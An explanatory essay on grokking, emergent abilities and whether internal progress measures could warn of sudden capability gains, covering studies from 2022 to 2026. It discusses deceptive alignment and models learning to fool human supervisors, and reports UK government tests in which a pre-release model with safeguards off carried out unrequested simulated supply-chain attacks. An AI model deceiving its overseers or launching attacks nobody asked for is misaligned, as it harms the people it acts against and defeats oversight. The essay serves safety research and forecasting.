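# What grokking implies for anticipating sudden capability gains in AI systems

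## Grokking and the safety argument built on it

Grokking is a pattern that some neural networks show during training. The network soon gets every training example right but keeps failing new examples of the same kind for a long time, then fairly abruptly learns to solve those too. Power, Burda and colleagues found the pattern in very small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles and named it in *Grokking* (2022).

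The result drew attention from people who worry about advanced AI, since a similar jump in a much larger system could produce a dangerous ability between one safety test and the next. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed one such network and found that it had been building its solution for thousands of updates before its test scores rose. Some researchers concluded that measurements taken inside a network might warn of sudden gains. Others doubt that findings from toy arithmetic apply to systems trained on vast amounts of text.

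### The experiment

On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 97 is subtracted from any total that reaches 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. A table of all such sums has 9,409 cells. If some cells are hidden, a person who notices the clock pattern can fill them in at once, but memorizing the visible cells doesn't help with the hidden ones.

Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on puzzles of this kind. It had two layers and roughly 400,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. The network received each number in the table as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They tried a dozen operations, including modular addition, subtraction and division, and the composition of permutations. For each run, they trained the network on a random share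 of the equations and tested it on the rest.

In each training step, the network answers a batch of training equations, a formula called the loss scores the answers, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends on how much probability the network gave the right answer, so it is highest for confident mistakes. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of equations on which the network's top guess is correct. Researchers plot both measures for the training equations and the held-out ones, and most people watch these curves when they train a network. Researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at chosen steps, so that they can examine them later.

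The best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss was even more misleading, because it got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000. Most practitioners would read that as increasing memorisation and a reason to stop the run.

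That run is an extreme case. To emphasise how late generalisation can begin, Power and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. Most of their other runs used weight decay. It helped more than any other adjustment they tried, more than halving the data the network needed to generalise compared with most of the alternatives.

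The delay before generalisation also depends heavily on the amount of data. When the network sees plenty of the table, the training and held-out curves track each other closely. Near the minimum amount of data needed to generalise, the delay grows sharply. For the composition of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table visible, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised its training data but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table visible. Forecasting grokking requires studying runs that fail as much as runs that succeed, because in both cases training accuracy reaches a perfect score and then stays flat.

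### How the experiment entered the safety debate

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the result almost immediately. In January 2022 he was writing a series of essays about how AI might surprise people who forecast by extending trend lines, under the physicist Philip Anderson's slogan "More Is Different". *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) uses "emergence" for a qualitative change that results from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. Most of its examples concern scale. Cheap storage made learning from data practical, more computing power let deep networks overtake simpler methods, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, could translate from a handful of examples without being trained to.

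Unlike the other examples in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, grokking happens while the network, the table and the training data stay the same and only the number of training steps grows. Steinhardt concluded that even a single model might go through sharp qualitative changes as it trains. A later theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), formally separates ability as a function of training steps, A(t), from ability as a function of model size, and gives grokking as the canonical example of change over training steps. Change over training steps is what matters to someone supervising a training run, who has one model and must decide whether to let it continue.

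Steinhardt made the safety argument in follow-up essays. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* he works through deceptive alignment, a thought experiment in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other aim. He says he is intuitively sceptical of such stories, but that thinking about emergence removes some of his scepticism. In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* he offers two rules of thumb. The first is that a capability that would help a model reach a lower training loss will probably appear in future, even if there is little sign of it now. The second is that larger models, trained on more and better data, tend to replace simple heuristics with complex ones. Based on these rules, he is particularly worried about two capabilities, fooling human supervisors and choosing actions for their long-term consequences.

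The first essay's case for sharpness is weak. It rests on four main examples, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency had probably shaped the list. Its two rules of thumb also concern which capabilities to expect, not when they will arrive. Later work on grokking, including the 2023 paper that Steinhardt wrote with four others, addresses timing. According to the paper's contributions note, he suggested that the team look for progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals that change gradually while a mechanism forms. Within about a year, he had cited grokking as evidence that training can produce surprising changes and helped show that grokking itself follows a long, orderly buildup.

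### Five claims inside one argument

People who cite grokking in discussions of AI risk tend to run several claims together. Separated, they are:

(a) Ordinary training metrics can give no notice of a coming ability.

(b) The network is already building the ability before the ability shows.

(c) Researchers can measure the building.

(d) Large models behave in the same way.

(e) The measurement would give a warning early enough to act on.

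Grokking alarms people because ordinary metrics give no warning of the jump in capability. It is less alarming only if the capability forms gradually out of sight, its progress can be measured, and the measurements give early warning. All three are needed, since a hidden process is no help if nobody can measure it or if it becomes measurable only when it is nearly complete. If large models do not learn this way, there is less reason to fear a jump of this kind in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), and equally little reason to trust a remedy developed on addition tables.

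Experiments on small networks give good evidence that loss curves provide little warning of a new ability, although another easily logged metric can change earlier. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Both the training loss and the held-out loss stayed flat between about step 1,400 and step 9,400, but the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly over the same period. That would have revealed that something was changing, but not what. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a more recent single-author preprint, tests the training loss more directly. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each became able to continue a repeated sequence. Even with the alarm threshold chosen in hindsight to favor the training loss, the alarm came a median of only 50 steps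 before the ability, which arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The modular addition network is again the main evidence for hidden construction. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the trained network used, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle. They then tested checkpoints from earlier in training with only that method left in place, or with only that method removed. The method was taking over from memorisation throughout the 8,000 steps in which the held-out loss stayed flat. The loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

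Some abilities may appear without this kind of warning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses mathematically how a single attention head (a component with which a transformer looks back over earlier text) learns to copy. With a simplified, linear form of attention, fluctuations grow before the transition, and copying then develops gradually. With softmax attention, the standard form, copying appears discontinuously and without a precursor, and the paper concludes that its onset cannot be predicted from anything observable. The theory describes an idealised learner, and its transition happens as the quantity of training data grows, so it does not translate directly into steps of a training run. Howe did find a precursor for a related copying ability that needs two cooperating heads, where the head that forms first gives the warning. Perhaps the two results are compatible because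 an ability with only one part has no earlier part to watch.

The 2023 result offers less help with advance warning than its reputation suggests. The team could build its progress measures only because it already had the finished network and knew which five rotation frequencies that network used. It acknowledges that it lacks a general notion of criticality that would let it predict the timing of the change in advance. Other researchers have since built detectors that do not require anyone to understand the network's method. Like any alarm, the detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) involves a tradeoff. Lowering its threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms, and raising it misses or delays some true alarms. Its held-out test had five runs that grokked and only twelve that did not, so a single false alarm changes the measured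 false-alarm rate by more than eight percentage points.

Early warning has the least support of the five. The best figure for language models comes from Howe, whose alarm based on the precursor head went off a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, around 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for an alarm based on the loss. He published his predictions before the data existed, which makes the result much more credible, and he limits his conclusions to small models and to named abilities whose precursor is already known. Whether 15% of a run would be enough warning depends on how the people warned plan to respond, and results from a two-layer network trained on an invented language are not enough to answer the question.

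The safety argument also claims that large models behave the same way, but there is reason to expect little grokking in frontier models. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking outside arithmetic, on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard setup, and the effect was usually weaker than on algorithmic data. Nanda and colleagues tried three further tasks, and on each the delay between memorising and generalising appeared when they restricted the network to a few hundred examples and vanished when they supplied fresh examples at every step. Large language models train on so much text that they seldom see the same passage twice, so they have little opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. For this reason, Nanda thought in 2022 that grokking itself was probably irrelevant to large models, though something underlying it might be relevant.

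### The phase-change hypothesis

In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum proposed that grokking is a side effect of a more common event, the phase change. A phase change is a short stretch of training in which performance on one capability rises sharply after a plateau. Their explanation starts with how a network learns a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

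The standard example is the circuit that lets a language model continue a repetition. Suppose the name "Marta Kowalczyk" appears early in a text and the model has just read "Marta" again. Two attention heads work together to predict the next word. One marks every position in the text with the word that came just before it. The other, called an induction head, searches for a position marked "Marta", finds "Kowalczyk" there, and predicts it. Each head contributes nothing without the other. But training strengthens a component only to the extent that a slightly stronger version would lower the loss, so at the start, when neither head exists, there is almost no pressure to build either one. Once one head is half formed, improving the other starts to lower the loss, which increases the benefit of improving the first. Progress accelerates until the circuit is complete. From outside, this looks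 like a long plateau followed by a sudden rise.

In the appendix to the later paper, Nanda and colleagues give three possible explanations for how the circuit starts to form. The network might wander at random until it finds a half-working circuit, but the steady hidden progress in the addition network is evidence against luck in that case. Alternatively, one part of the circuit might first be useful alone. They ruled this out as a full explanation by training a network on random symbols with a repeated passage, where knowing the previous symbol is useless on its own. The network still learned to continue the repetition. They favoured a third explanation, that a randomly initialised network already contains faint, accidental versions of many circuits. For instance, a head that attends equally to all earlier words picks up some information about the previous word, which gives the second head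 a slight advantage to build on.

Grokking then needs limited data and some pressure towards small weights, as well as a phase change. Memorising requires larger weights with each additional example, while the weights needed for a general rule stay the same size, so beyond a certain amount of data the rule needs smaller weights. The rule is also harder to reach, so the network memorises first and weight decay slowly moves it towards the rule. The famous division run does not fit this account easily because it had no weight decay, whereas Nanda's networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or a comparable constraint. Nanda and colleagues speculate that abrupt spikes in the loss, which often occur in runs without weight decay, happen to exert a similar pressure.

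The evidence that one training curve can contain several phase changes comes from a network that learned to add five-digit numbers. There are ten billion possible pairs, so the network practically never saw the same sum twice. Its training and held-out loss coincided, so it did not grok. Nanda and Lieberum plotted the loss separately for each of the answer's six digits and found that each had its own sudden drop at its own time. Most of these drops appear as small bumps in the average loss. The second digit's drop, around step 270, overlaps the end of the first digit's, which began around step 150, and is not visible in the average. This is a small example of what people fear from large models, that an ability could arrive without a visible change in the overall metric. The order of the drops varied from run to run, though the two leading digits tended to come first.

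Nanda and Lieberum then suggested that each of the many circuits in a large language model may form in its own phase change, so that the smooth loss curve developers see would be the sum of thousands of small jumps at different times. They rightly labelled this speculation. In the addition task, the researchers knew beforehand that the answer had six parts and where to look for each, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The loss curve would also be smooth if most abilities grew gradually, so we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is true.

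Nanda himself pointed out that a broad ability, such as deception or a model's awareness of its own situation, may depend on many circuits that form at different times. If so, the averaging that hides individual jumps in the loss would also spread out the arrival of the ability, and testers might see it improve gradually even though each circuit formed suddenly. This complicates the alarming version of the hypothesis, in which such an ability might appear within a short stretch of training, too fast for testers to catch a clumsy early attempt.

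## Deciding what counts as a sudden capability gain

Anyone who wants to warn of a sudden gain must define it in advance by choosing an ability, a score to measure it, a threshold the score must cross, and an axis along which the crossing must be sudden. A careless choice of any of these can make a jump appear or disappear.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites the well-known example of three-digit addition. A language model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and a model with 175 billion got 80%. The last jump looks sudden, but the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next one, and the comparison includes no models in between. A forecaster who set the threshold at 5% would credit the 13-billion model with the ability, while one who set it at 50% would credit only the largest. Both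 thresholds rely on marking whole answers right or wrong, and a score that counted correct digits might rise more evenly.

Once the forecaster has made these choices, the event is the first step at which the score crosses the threshold, and a warning's lead time is the number of steps between the warning and the event. Lead time can depend heavily on the threshold. In the original grokking paper, the division network's held-out accuracy climbed between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. A warning at step 150,000 would have come about 50,000 steps late if the event is the first sign of generalisation, but roughly 850,000 steps early if the event is 99% held-out accuracy, the criterion Power and colleagues used when they timed other runs.

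### Training steps, model size and release dates

Grokking happens over training steps within a single model. Most research on jumps in language models instead compares models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and each point on its charts is a separate model. News coverage mostly tracks gains by release date, comparing this month's best product with last year's. Those products differ in size, training data, training method and surrounding software, and often come from different companies.

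An ability can jump over training steps without jumping across model sizes, and vice versa. If an ability grows slowly over the last fifth of training, but only in models above a certain size, it would look gradual to someone watching a run and sudden to someone comparing finished models. If an ability instead appears within a few hundred steps, early in training, in models of every size, a chart of finished models would show no jump, and someone testing checkpoints might miss the moment it arrived. The faster an ability arrives during training, the more often supervisors need to test the run.

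The effects of training steps and model size are sometimes related. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints of each, saved about every 43 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They plotted the test scores against the pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. More steps and more weights both lowered the loss, and the points from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same scores if their losses matched.

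That would help forecasters if it held everywhere, but Du and colleagues used the same text, tokens and basic model design throughout. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on other tasks after a change in the data. The loss at which an ability appeared in one family of models may be a poor guide to the next family.

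### How scoring can create a jump

Most claims of emergence rest on scores that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scores can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

Their argument starts from the well-supported observation that the loss on new text falls smoothly as models grow. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gave to the correct token, so if the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly. If an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero over most of the range of p and then climbs steeply.

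The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compares this to a combination lock in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. For an answer of ten digits, the arithmetic is:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
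| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds less than one correct digit per answer, but it raises the exact-match score, the share of perfect answers, by 55 percentage points. One more percentage point of per-digit accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when the model starts at 0.50, and about 6 points when it starts at 0.95.

Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model at 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a 100-question test, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and a reader of the chart will conclude that it can't do the task at all.

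Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument in three ways. First, they gave two arithmetic tasks to four OpenAI models of different sizes. When they scored whole answers, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest model beat chance. Second, they reviewed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. Third, they created a jump on purpose. They trained image-compression networks of increasing size and counted an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cut-off. The errors shrank smoothly as the networks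 grew, but with the right cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly.

The third check is the most convincing, because Schaeffer and colleagues knew that the underlying change wasn't abrupt. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker than it looks in the charts. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, and four points with a 26-fold gap between the last two can't establish smoothness any better than a jump. The 92% figure may also partly reflect how common those two scores are. Schaeffer and colleagues do make a fair point that some apparent jumps will be due to chance. Their figures of more than 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations, not the million they wrote, but that is still enough to produce some.

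In the paper, Schaeffer and his co-authors cautiously concluded that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models might still have real ones. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

A forecaster who sees per-digit accuracy pass 0.8 can calculate that exact matches on ten-digit answers will rise from 11% to 35% if per-digit accuracy reaches 0.9. But some abilities are useful only when every step is right. A program that breaks into a computer usually fails entirely if one instruction is wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim. The graded score makes the change easier to predict, but it doesn't make the consequences more gradual.

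Ng is more optimistic. He expects AI systems to get better at deception gradually, as they do at arithmetic, and is confident that continued testing will leave plenty of time to spot problems. The arithmetic results don't justify that confidence, because smooth improvement can still be fast. Per-digit accuracy could go from 0.90 to 0.99 between two consecutive tests. His conclusion also depends on testers tracking a graded score. They can count correct digits for addition, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for deception.

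### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Berti and colleagues doubt that changing the metric makes the jumps go away. They consider counting wrong tokens a strange way to measure arithmetic, because a model that writes 2724 when the answer is 9724 has made one mistake by that count but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a logarithmic vertical axis in one set of charts, which makes a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. And they dispute the statistical test for a jump, which divides the full range of scores by the median gap between neighbouring models and requires a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, despite the leap between the last two.

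The objection about 2724 matters less for forecasting arithmetic skill than for judging it, because a score that describes the skill poorly can still help predict it later. The other two objections are harder to dismiss.

Some jumps also appeared under scores that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list tasks on the elements of the periodic table and French-to-English translation among the examples. The translation example is weaker than it looks because its usual score, BLEU, counts matching sequences of up to four words but drops to zero if no four-word sequence matches. Schaeffer and colleagues had identified BLEU as another score that can create jumps.

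Du and colleagues have better evidence. They tested their checkpoints on two large collections of exam questions, one English and one Chinese, and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a continuous score. It stayed at the level of random guessing until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. Scores on two sets of mathematical word problems, with answers marked right or wrong, started improving at about the same loss, while scores on eight easier tasks improved from the beginning. The onset was sharp, but performance then climbed gradually. Extrapolating from the flat part of such a curve would not predict the rise, but frequent testing would detect the ability while it was still weak. A second continuous score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, was already improving before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement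 doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

Both sides of this dispute usually train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of its data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training set. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could do it and one that could not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains one network of each size might therefore see gradual or sudden improvement, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the loss.

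They found the same split in a small commercial language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after scrambling its final layers in 80 different ways and resuming its training on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some versions scored near 0% on the exam, while others scored at least 25%, the rate for random guessing. The versions near 0% had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a fairly shallow skill separated the two groups. Still, a developer who trains one very large model gets only one draw from the distribution. Near the threshold, a forecaster can therefore give only a probability that the run will land in one group or the other, even with a perfect understanding of the average.

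Other experiments show sharp changes over training steps, as grokking does. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a network that learned to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. At first it copied the entries it could see and wrote zero for the rest. Near step 15,000 its training loss dropped suddenly, and by the end of training it could fill in the gaps accurately. The loss is a squared error, which has no cut-off that could create a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of a small model's language, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time, and presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation. It is some evidence, but the statistics all describe the same model's language, so a single change in its output could move them together.

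Conversely, a smooth score can hide sudden gains, because many sudden drops in loss at different times add up to a gentle slope. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) recorded the loss separately for each example and grouped the examples whose losses changed together. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer. They then split each example's change in loss according to the direction the network had moved in the space of possible weights. This revealed another group, examples that require carrying a one, which the plain losses had missed. An example's total loss can obscure when a model learns each skill, because the example can depend on two skills learned at different times.

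This supports Nanda and Lieberum's speculation about the smooth loss curves of language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which studied a different type of language model, found clear transitions in performance on phrases of particular lengths while the overall loss on held-out text fell smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when the curve bends most sharply, but every curve has such a moment, even a gradual one. The date marks when a skill's growth accelerated most, and only the shape of the curve can show whether the skill arrived abruptly.

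Averaging also limits what the largest study on the sceptical side can show. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 openly available models on twelve benchmarks, which found continuous curves, with some dips, and no sharp transition on any benchmark. But pooling thousands of models from different families smooths out jumps that happen at different sizes, just as averaging over examples does. The study is good evidence against a universal model size at which abilities appear, but weak evidence about any one family.

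Whole-answer scoring explains many of the famous examples of sudden jumps, but some sharp changes remain when researchers remove it, so the evidence does not settle whether jumps in general are real. To guard against seeing false jumps or missing real ones, a forecaster can record a pass-or-fail score for the outcome that matters and a continuous score for the same task, broken down by type of question.

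### Is grokking itself sudden?

Unlike many emergent abilities, grokking still looks sudden when measured with a continuous metric. The network's answer is a single symbol, so the score is not distorted by the p^L effect of requiring every digit in a string to be right. Accuracy still involves a cut-off, because only the network's top guess counts, but held-out loss does not. In the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, held-out loss fell steeply at the end of its plateau while held-out accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%.

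However, continuous scores aren't necessarily helpful. The division network's held-out loss worsened for most of the first 100,000 steps, so a forecaster tracking it would have grown more pessimistic as generalisation approached.

Nanda and colleagues took measurements inside the network and found that the general method formed gradually throughout the plateau. They concluded that grokking is not a sudden shift, although the network's behaviour still changed abruptly. Whether grokking counts as sudden therefore depends on whether the score measures the network's behaviour or how much of the general method has formed inside it.

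Some alignment researchers make a more basic objection, that even the behaviour is often less sudden than the name and the famous chart suggest. "Grokking" implies a flash of understanding, and the chart has a logarithmic step axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Steps 1 to 1,000,000 cover six tenfold increases, so the climb from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 fills only one-sixth of the width and looks abrupt, even though it takes 90% of the steps.

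On a linear axis, the same run shows a long climb. The network memorises its training examples within the first 0.1% of the run. Held-out accuracy stays low until about the 10% mark, then climbs over the remaining 90%. Someone who tested the network every 10,000 steps would have had around 90 readings during the climb, so ordinary testing alone would have given ample warning.

The objection holds for that run but not for all of them. The division network was trained without weight decay, and networks trained with it often generalise much faster once they start. Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network with weight decay, and its rise in performance took up only a small part of a 40,000-step run, even on a linear axis. Generalisation is delayed in both the slow and fast cases, which is why some researchers prefer the term "delayed generalisation". Only the fast cases require warning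 signs inside the network, because in the slow ones a weak early version of the ability provides the warning.

### The frontier record of 2025 and 2026

Almost all public data on the most capable models compare them by release date. Outsiders can use these data to tell whether abilities are arriving quickly, or faster than expected, but not whether an ability appeared abruptly within a training run, because they mostly see scores for finished models.

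The broadest measure shows little sign of a jump. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the period since September 2024. But the index averages many tests, so, like an average loss curve, it could stay on trend even if several abilities arrived abruptly at different times.

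ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, looks like the opposite case. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This rise took under six months, which is very fast, although the July result shows that it came in at least two stages.

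On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33 that separated the July and September models on the standard harness. A forecaster who had set the event at 90% would have had to say in advance which harness counted. With the wrong choice, a change in software could trigger the event without any change to the model's weights.

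Results on hacking matter more for safety than results on puzzles. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that progress on autonomous cyber tasks was running above its earlier trend. A result above the trend comes closer than a high score to what Wei and colleagues meant by unpredictable. But a few results above the trend line could mean a one-time jump, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or a line that fitted the earlier models badly, and it takes several more model releases to tell which.

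The combination lock example also applies to a newer result from the institute. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures depend on both what a model can do and what it tends to do, so they don't measure ability alone. They also count only completed attacks. If such an attack took ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 76% to 88% would account for the whole increase.

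## Building an internal progress measure by reverse engineering

A forecaster who has defined an event needs a metric that starts to change well before the event happens. When grokking is fast, that metric has to be measured inside the network. The idea of a progress measure, and the first good evidence that one could exist, came from a study of a different puzzle.

### Hidden progress on a parity puzzle

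*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied networks learning sparse parity. Each example is a string of n numbers, each either +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of k of them, always at the same positions, which the network has to find. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

The puzzle is hard because a learner's score doesn't show when it is close to the solution. A learner that has found two of the three positions but picks a wrong third is right half the time, the same as guessing.

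Many kinds of network solved the puzzle anyway. In nearly all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly, although the network saw fresh examples at every step and so had nothing to memorise. One explanation is that training changes the weights at random until they happen to reach the right values. The other is that the network improves steadily in a way that doesn't show up in the error.

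Barak et al. had good reasons to reject the idea that the network finds the solution by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, the runs finished at similar times. The starting weights largely determined how long learning took, which is hard to explain if the network was searching at random.

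Their own explanation is that, from the first updates, training on average changes the weights at relevant positions slightly more than the others, and the difference builds up step by step. They worked this out exactly for a simplified network that splits the string into k blocks with one relevant position in each, takes a weighted sum over each block, and multiplies the sums together. When the strings are long, that network's error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the training before it succeeds, while guessing gives an error of 50%.

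Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as a single number that can be computed from the weights and that predicts how much longer the network needs to train. They tried the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew gradually throughout the plateau. Weights change during any training, so this growth means little on its own, but the team found that the measure behaved differently in networks trained on noise.

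The largest weight change shows that a network is making progress, but not what it is learning. Nanda and colleagues wanted a measure tied to a specific mechanism. Their criteria for a progress measure were also slightly different, requiring that it change smoothly, come before the jump, and have a causal link to it.

### From a finished network to two measures

They began reverse engineering their addition network after training it. The training set contained about 3,830 sums, 30% of the addition table modulo 113, and each step used all of them. After 40,000 steps, the network could add any pair in the table.

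The network represents each input number as a list of 128 values, called its embedding. The clue to how the network worked was that these values rose and fell in regular waves as the input ran from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength in the embedding. The later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and his co-authors call the key frequencies.

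Each frequency is a way of laying the numbers around a circle. At frequency 14, adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. To add a and b, the network adds their angles. Adding 113 completes a whole number of turns, so the angle depends only on the sum mod 113. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is the frequency, and this score is exactly 1 when c is right.

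With only one frequency, the network would give too many wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for the wrong one. With five frequencies, the right answer scores well above all the others.

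The team tested their description of the network by splitting its output scores into waves of different frequencies and removing some of them. Without the key frequencies, the network did worse than chance. With only the key frequencies, its loss was 70% lower than with its full output. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, gave the same pattern. Without their key frequencies, those four had losses between 6.5 and 11, compared with about 4.7 for guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

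The two deletions are also the two progress measures. All that remains is to apply them to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

**Restricted loss** is the loss computed from only the parts of the output that depend on a + b at the key frequencies. If it falls, the general method on its own has become better at producing answers.

**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only those parts. A memorised list of 3,830 answers should be spread thinly over all the waves rather than concentrated in a particular five, so deleting those five should do it little harm. So if the excluded loss is low, the network is answering its training examples from memory. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the network still gets those examples right but now relies on the general method.

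Computed over the whole run, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls with the training loss |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The hidden growth lasts 8,000 steps, which is 57% of the time the network needed to learn the task and nearly six times as long as it took to memorise the training examples.

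Those 8,000 steps are an upper bound on the lead time if the event is the moment the held-out loss starts to drop. An alarm needs a threshold high enough that the rise in excluded loss is unmistakable, and some of the 8,000 steps would have passed before the loss reached it.

Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee a gradual signal either. The team also tracked how unevenly the strength of the weights was distributed across frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient rose slowly during the first two phases, then sharply during cleanup, at about the same time as the behaviour changed.

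### An ability that is forming and an ability that is masked

That run contains two situations that a safety team would want to treat differently. In the first, the network is still building the mechanism, and no method could get good answers from it. In the second, the mechanism already works, but leftover memorisation overwhelms its output, so the network fails tests it would pass if someone deleted the interfering parts.

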